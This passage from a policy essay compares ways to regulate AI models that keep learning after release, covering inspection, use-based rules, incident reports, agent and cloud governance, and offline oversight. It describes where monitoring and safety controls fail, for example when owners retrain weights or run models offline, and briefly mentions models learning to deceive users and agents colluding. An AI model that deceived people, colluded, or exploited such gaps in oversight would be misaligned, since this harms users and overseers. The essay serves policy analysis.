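Wilf-Townsend also discusses regulating how developers let their models change. For a household robot, a regulator might require that learning can adjust the robot's grip but not its maximum force, and that the owner can restore its factory settings. The manufacturer might also have to simulate months of use before selling the robot. A single set of rules would then cover every copy, without anyone seeing the individual updates.

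The EU's rules for high-risk systems already work somewhat like this, because providers must set requirements in advance and monitor their systems after release. *Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that providers of any AI system could do the same voluntarily.

Deciding what to forbid is difficult with general-purpose models. A manufacturer can list the movements a robot needs to learn, but a developer can't list everything a language model might usefully learn from its owner. The same lesson in computer security could also help one person protect a network and another break into it.

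Open-weight models make upstream control harder still. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If researchers discover a year after release that a model learns to write malware from very little data, the developer can publish a warning and a safer version, but people who have the original weights can ignore both. Licence terms that forbid certain kinds of training are also hard to enforce if nobody knows who has broken them.

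Any duty on the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to take effect before release. Evaluators could try to teach the model dangerous skills, using the data and hardware that a determined owner might have. If they succeeded, the developer could remove some of the relevant material from the training data, retrain the model and have it tested again, or decide not to publish the weights. Withholding the weights would also affect researchers and small companies with harmless plans for the model. One country's rules would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing a similar model.

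### Rules for particular uses

Downstream rules apply to the people and companies that use AI. A law against charging members of one ethnic group more for insurance can apply whether the insurer used a frozen model, a learning model or a spreadsheet. The EU's high-risk rules rely partly on this principle. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reports that some US states have considered bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

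Such rules can apply very broadly. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a social media algorithm chooses who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed an assessment just to post one.

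They also doubt that regulating uses can deal with a model that deceives people. In their view, a model acquires that tendency during training, and its users can rarely detect it. With on-device learning, the tendency could develop on the user's own device, but most users would still be unable to detect it. A hospital could hire someone to test its copy every month, but a family probably couldn't.

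Such rules also do little about what people do in private. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes. Criminal law can punish someone who trains a model at home to commit fraud, but usually only after the police have found a victim and traced the crime.

### Reporting incidents

A harm or near miss prompts an incident report, so nobody needs to see the model's weights to write one. SB 53 already requires certain frontier developers to send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities too, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

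Reports are most useful when many copies develop the same fault. Suppose the way a phone assistant learns leads it to give seriously harmful medical advice to one owner in 100,000 each year. Across 5.7 million devices, that would be 57 cases a year. If owners reported only a tenth, the manufacturer would receive about six reports, which might be enough to find the common cause and correct the learning software.

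A single copy that goes wrong would produce at most one report, and only after the incident. The owner might not realise that the assistant had learned anything unusual, or might be the person who taught it. Most of the duties also fall on frontier developers, who may never hear about an incident involving a small model on someone's computer.

### Systems, agents and cloud services

To address capability gains that don't come from the base model, Goemans and colleagues would add further layers of oversight. One is system governance, which gives duties to companies that build products on other companies' models. Most of these products, such as language-learning apps, add little to what the model can already do, so ordinary laws may be enough. But a company whose coding assistant is much more capable than the base model would have to test the whole assistant. If the assistant kept learning,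 the tests would have to account for that learning. Regulators would still have to find the few products that need this attention among a very large number of others.

Agent governance sets limits on what AI agents can do on someone's behalf. It includes restrictions on access, unique identifiers for agents and agreed ways for agents to communicate. For example, a bank could let a personal assistant pay bills of up to $200 and ask the owner to approve anything larger. This limit would hold whatever the assistant had learned, because the bank would enforce it. It would not stop a series of small fraudulent payments, or prevent the assistant from giving its owner instructions for making a weapon.

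Agents can also fail as a group, by working at cross purposes or colluding. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal these failures, and they may be harder to anticipate if each agent has learned from a different owner.

Cloud governance relies on the companies that run models for others. A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, watch for unusual amounts of computation and use software to detect signs of misuse. Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising together. If a filter detected possible work on a pathogen just as a customer's computing use jumped, the company might examine that customer's logs, unless the customer was a known laboratory with a good reason for the work. Privacy law, confidential contracts and cost are all obstacles, and nobody has studied in depth whether the idea is feasible.

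### What stops working offline

Many of the tools for overseeing a model in use already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the earlier study of hardware mechanisms, rates 20 such tools using evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For 15 of them, at least one major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. These include identity checks, output filters, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and sandboxes, which isolate the tools an agent uses from the rest of a computer system.

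Available technology may not stop a determined opponent. Ansari judges 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers.

Someone who trains their own copy of a model has different advantages. Ansari's analysis suggests that the location of each control matters most. Changing the weights can remove safety behaviour stored in them. A permission check in the surrounding software can survive retraining, as long as the owner doesn't control that software too. A filter or account suspension on a company's server also survives, unless the owner can run the model elsewhere.

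Usage records, identity checks, access licences, request limits and remote suspension all require the model's traffic to pass through a company's servers, so none of them work when an owner runs an open-weight model offline. Output filters and tool permissions work only if the owner leaves them in place. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor offline models and relies on hardware controls instead, but on an ordinary desktop computer these also depend on the owner's cooperation.

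Being offline is less of a problem for a managed product. Limits built into a farm robot's software can still work without a signal, and the robot can send incident reports or receive corrections when it reconnects. Until then, the manufacturer can't stop it remotely.

More monitoring would also reduce users' privacy, even when models stay online. Ansari thinks that checking individual requests to a model is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. OpenAI already keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, though some business customers can arrange to have no data retained. Giving governments regular access to such logs would reduce privacy much further.

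### Preparing for harm

Some protections don't require access to the model. Goemans and colleagues use the term societal resilience for measures that help communities withstand and recover from harm. A model that runs offline might help someone plan a biological attack, but that person may still need to order DNA from a supplier. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a frontier model, a model on a phone or a textbook.

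This requirement covers only researchers with federal funding, so other buyers could still look for a less careful supplier. Cyberattacks may not involve a physical purchase, so hospitals, banks and power companies would need better defences against them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that defenders will have to use frontier models themselves. Resilience is expensive, and much of the cost would fall on organisations that had no part in building the dangerous model, but it is the only proposal here that still works when nobody knows the model exists.

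The table compares the proposals in all three cases, on the assumption that companies obey the law but the owner of an open-weight model might not.

| Proposal | Central continual learning | Local learning on a managed product | Local learning on an open-weight model its owner controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring inspection | Strong, because inspectors can test current and saved versions | Partial: inspectors can test the learning software and a sample of copies | Very weak after release, since there is no provider to inspect |
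| Entity-based regulation | Strong for companies above the spending threshold | Partial: covers the manufacturer's design choices, but not what each copy learns | Covers only a large developer's conduct before release |
| Upstream duties on the base model | Useful, although the company can also check each update | Strong for narrow products, weaker for general assistants | Limited to choices before release, and the owner can remove restrictions |
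| Rules for particular uses | Apply to business users | Apply to business users, who may struggle to test their copies | Apply to business users, but are hard to enforce in private |
| Incident reporting | Strong, because the company has records and can correct the model | Good for faults shared by many copies | Weak: reports come late, if at all |
| System governance | The product's provider tests the whole system as it learns | The manufacturer tests the product and its learning software | Weak if the owner builds the system |
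| Agent governance | The company and outside services can both enforce limits | Built-in limits and outside services both help | Only limits enforced by outside services are reliable |
| Cloud governance | Technically possible, with serious privacy problems | Covers only functions that use a server | Fails offline |
| Societal resilience | Helps | Helps | Helps, and may be the main protection against a hostile owner |
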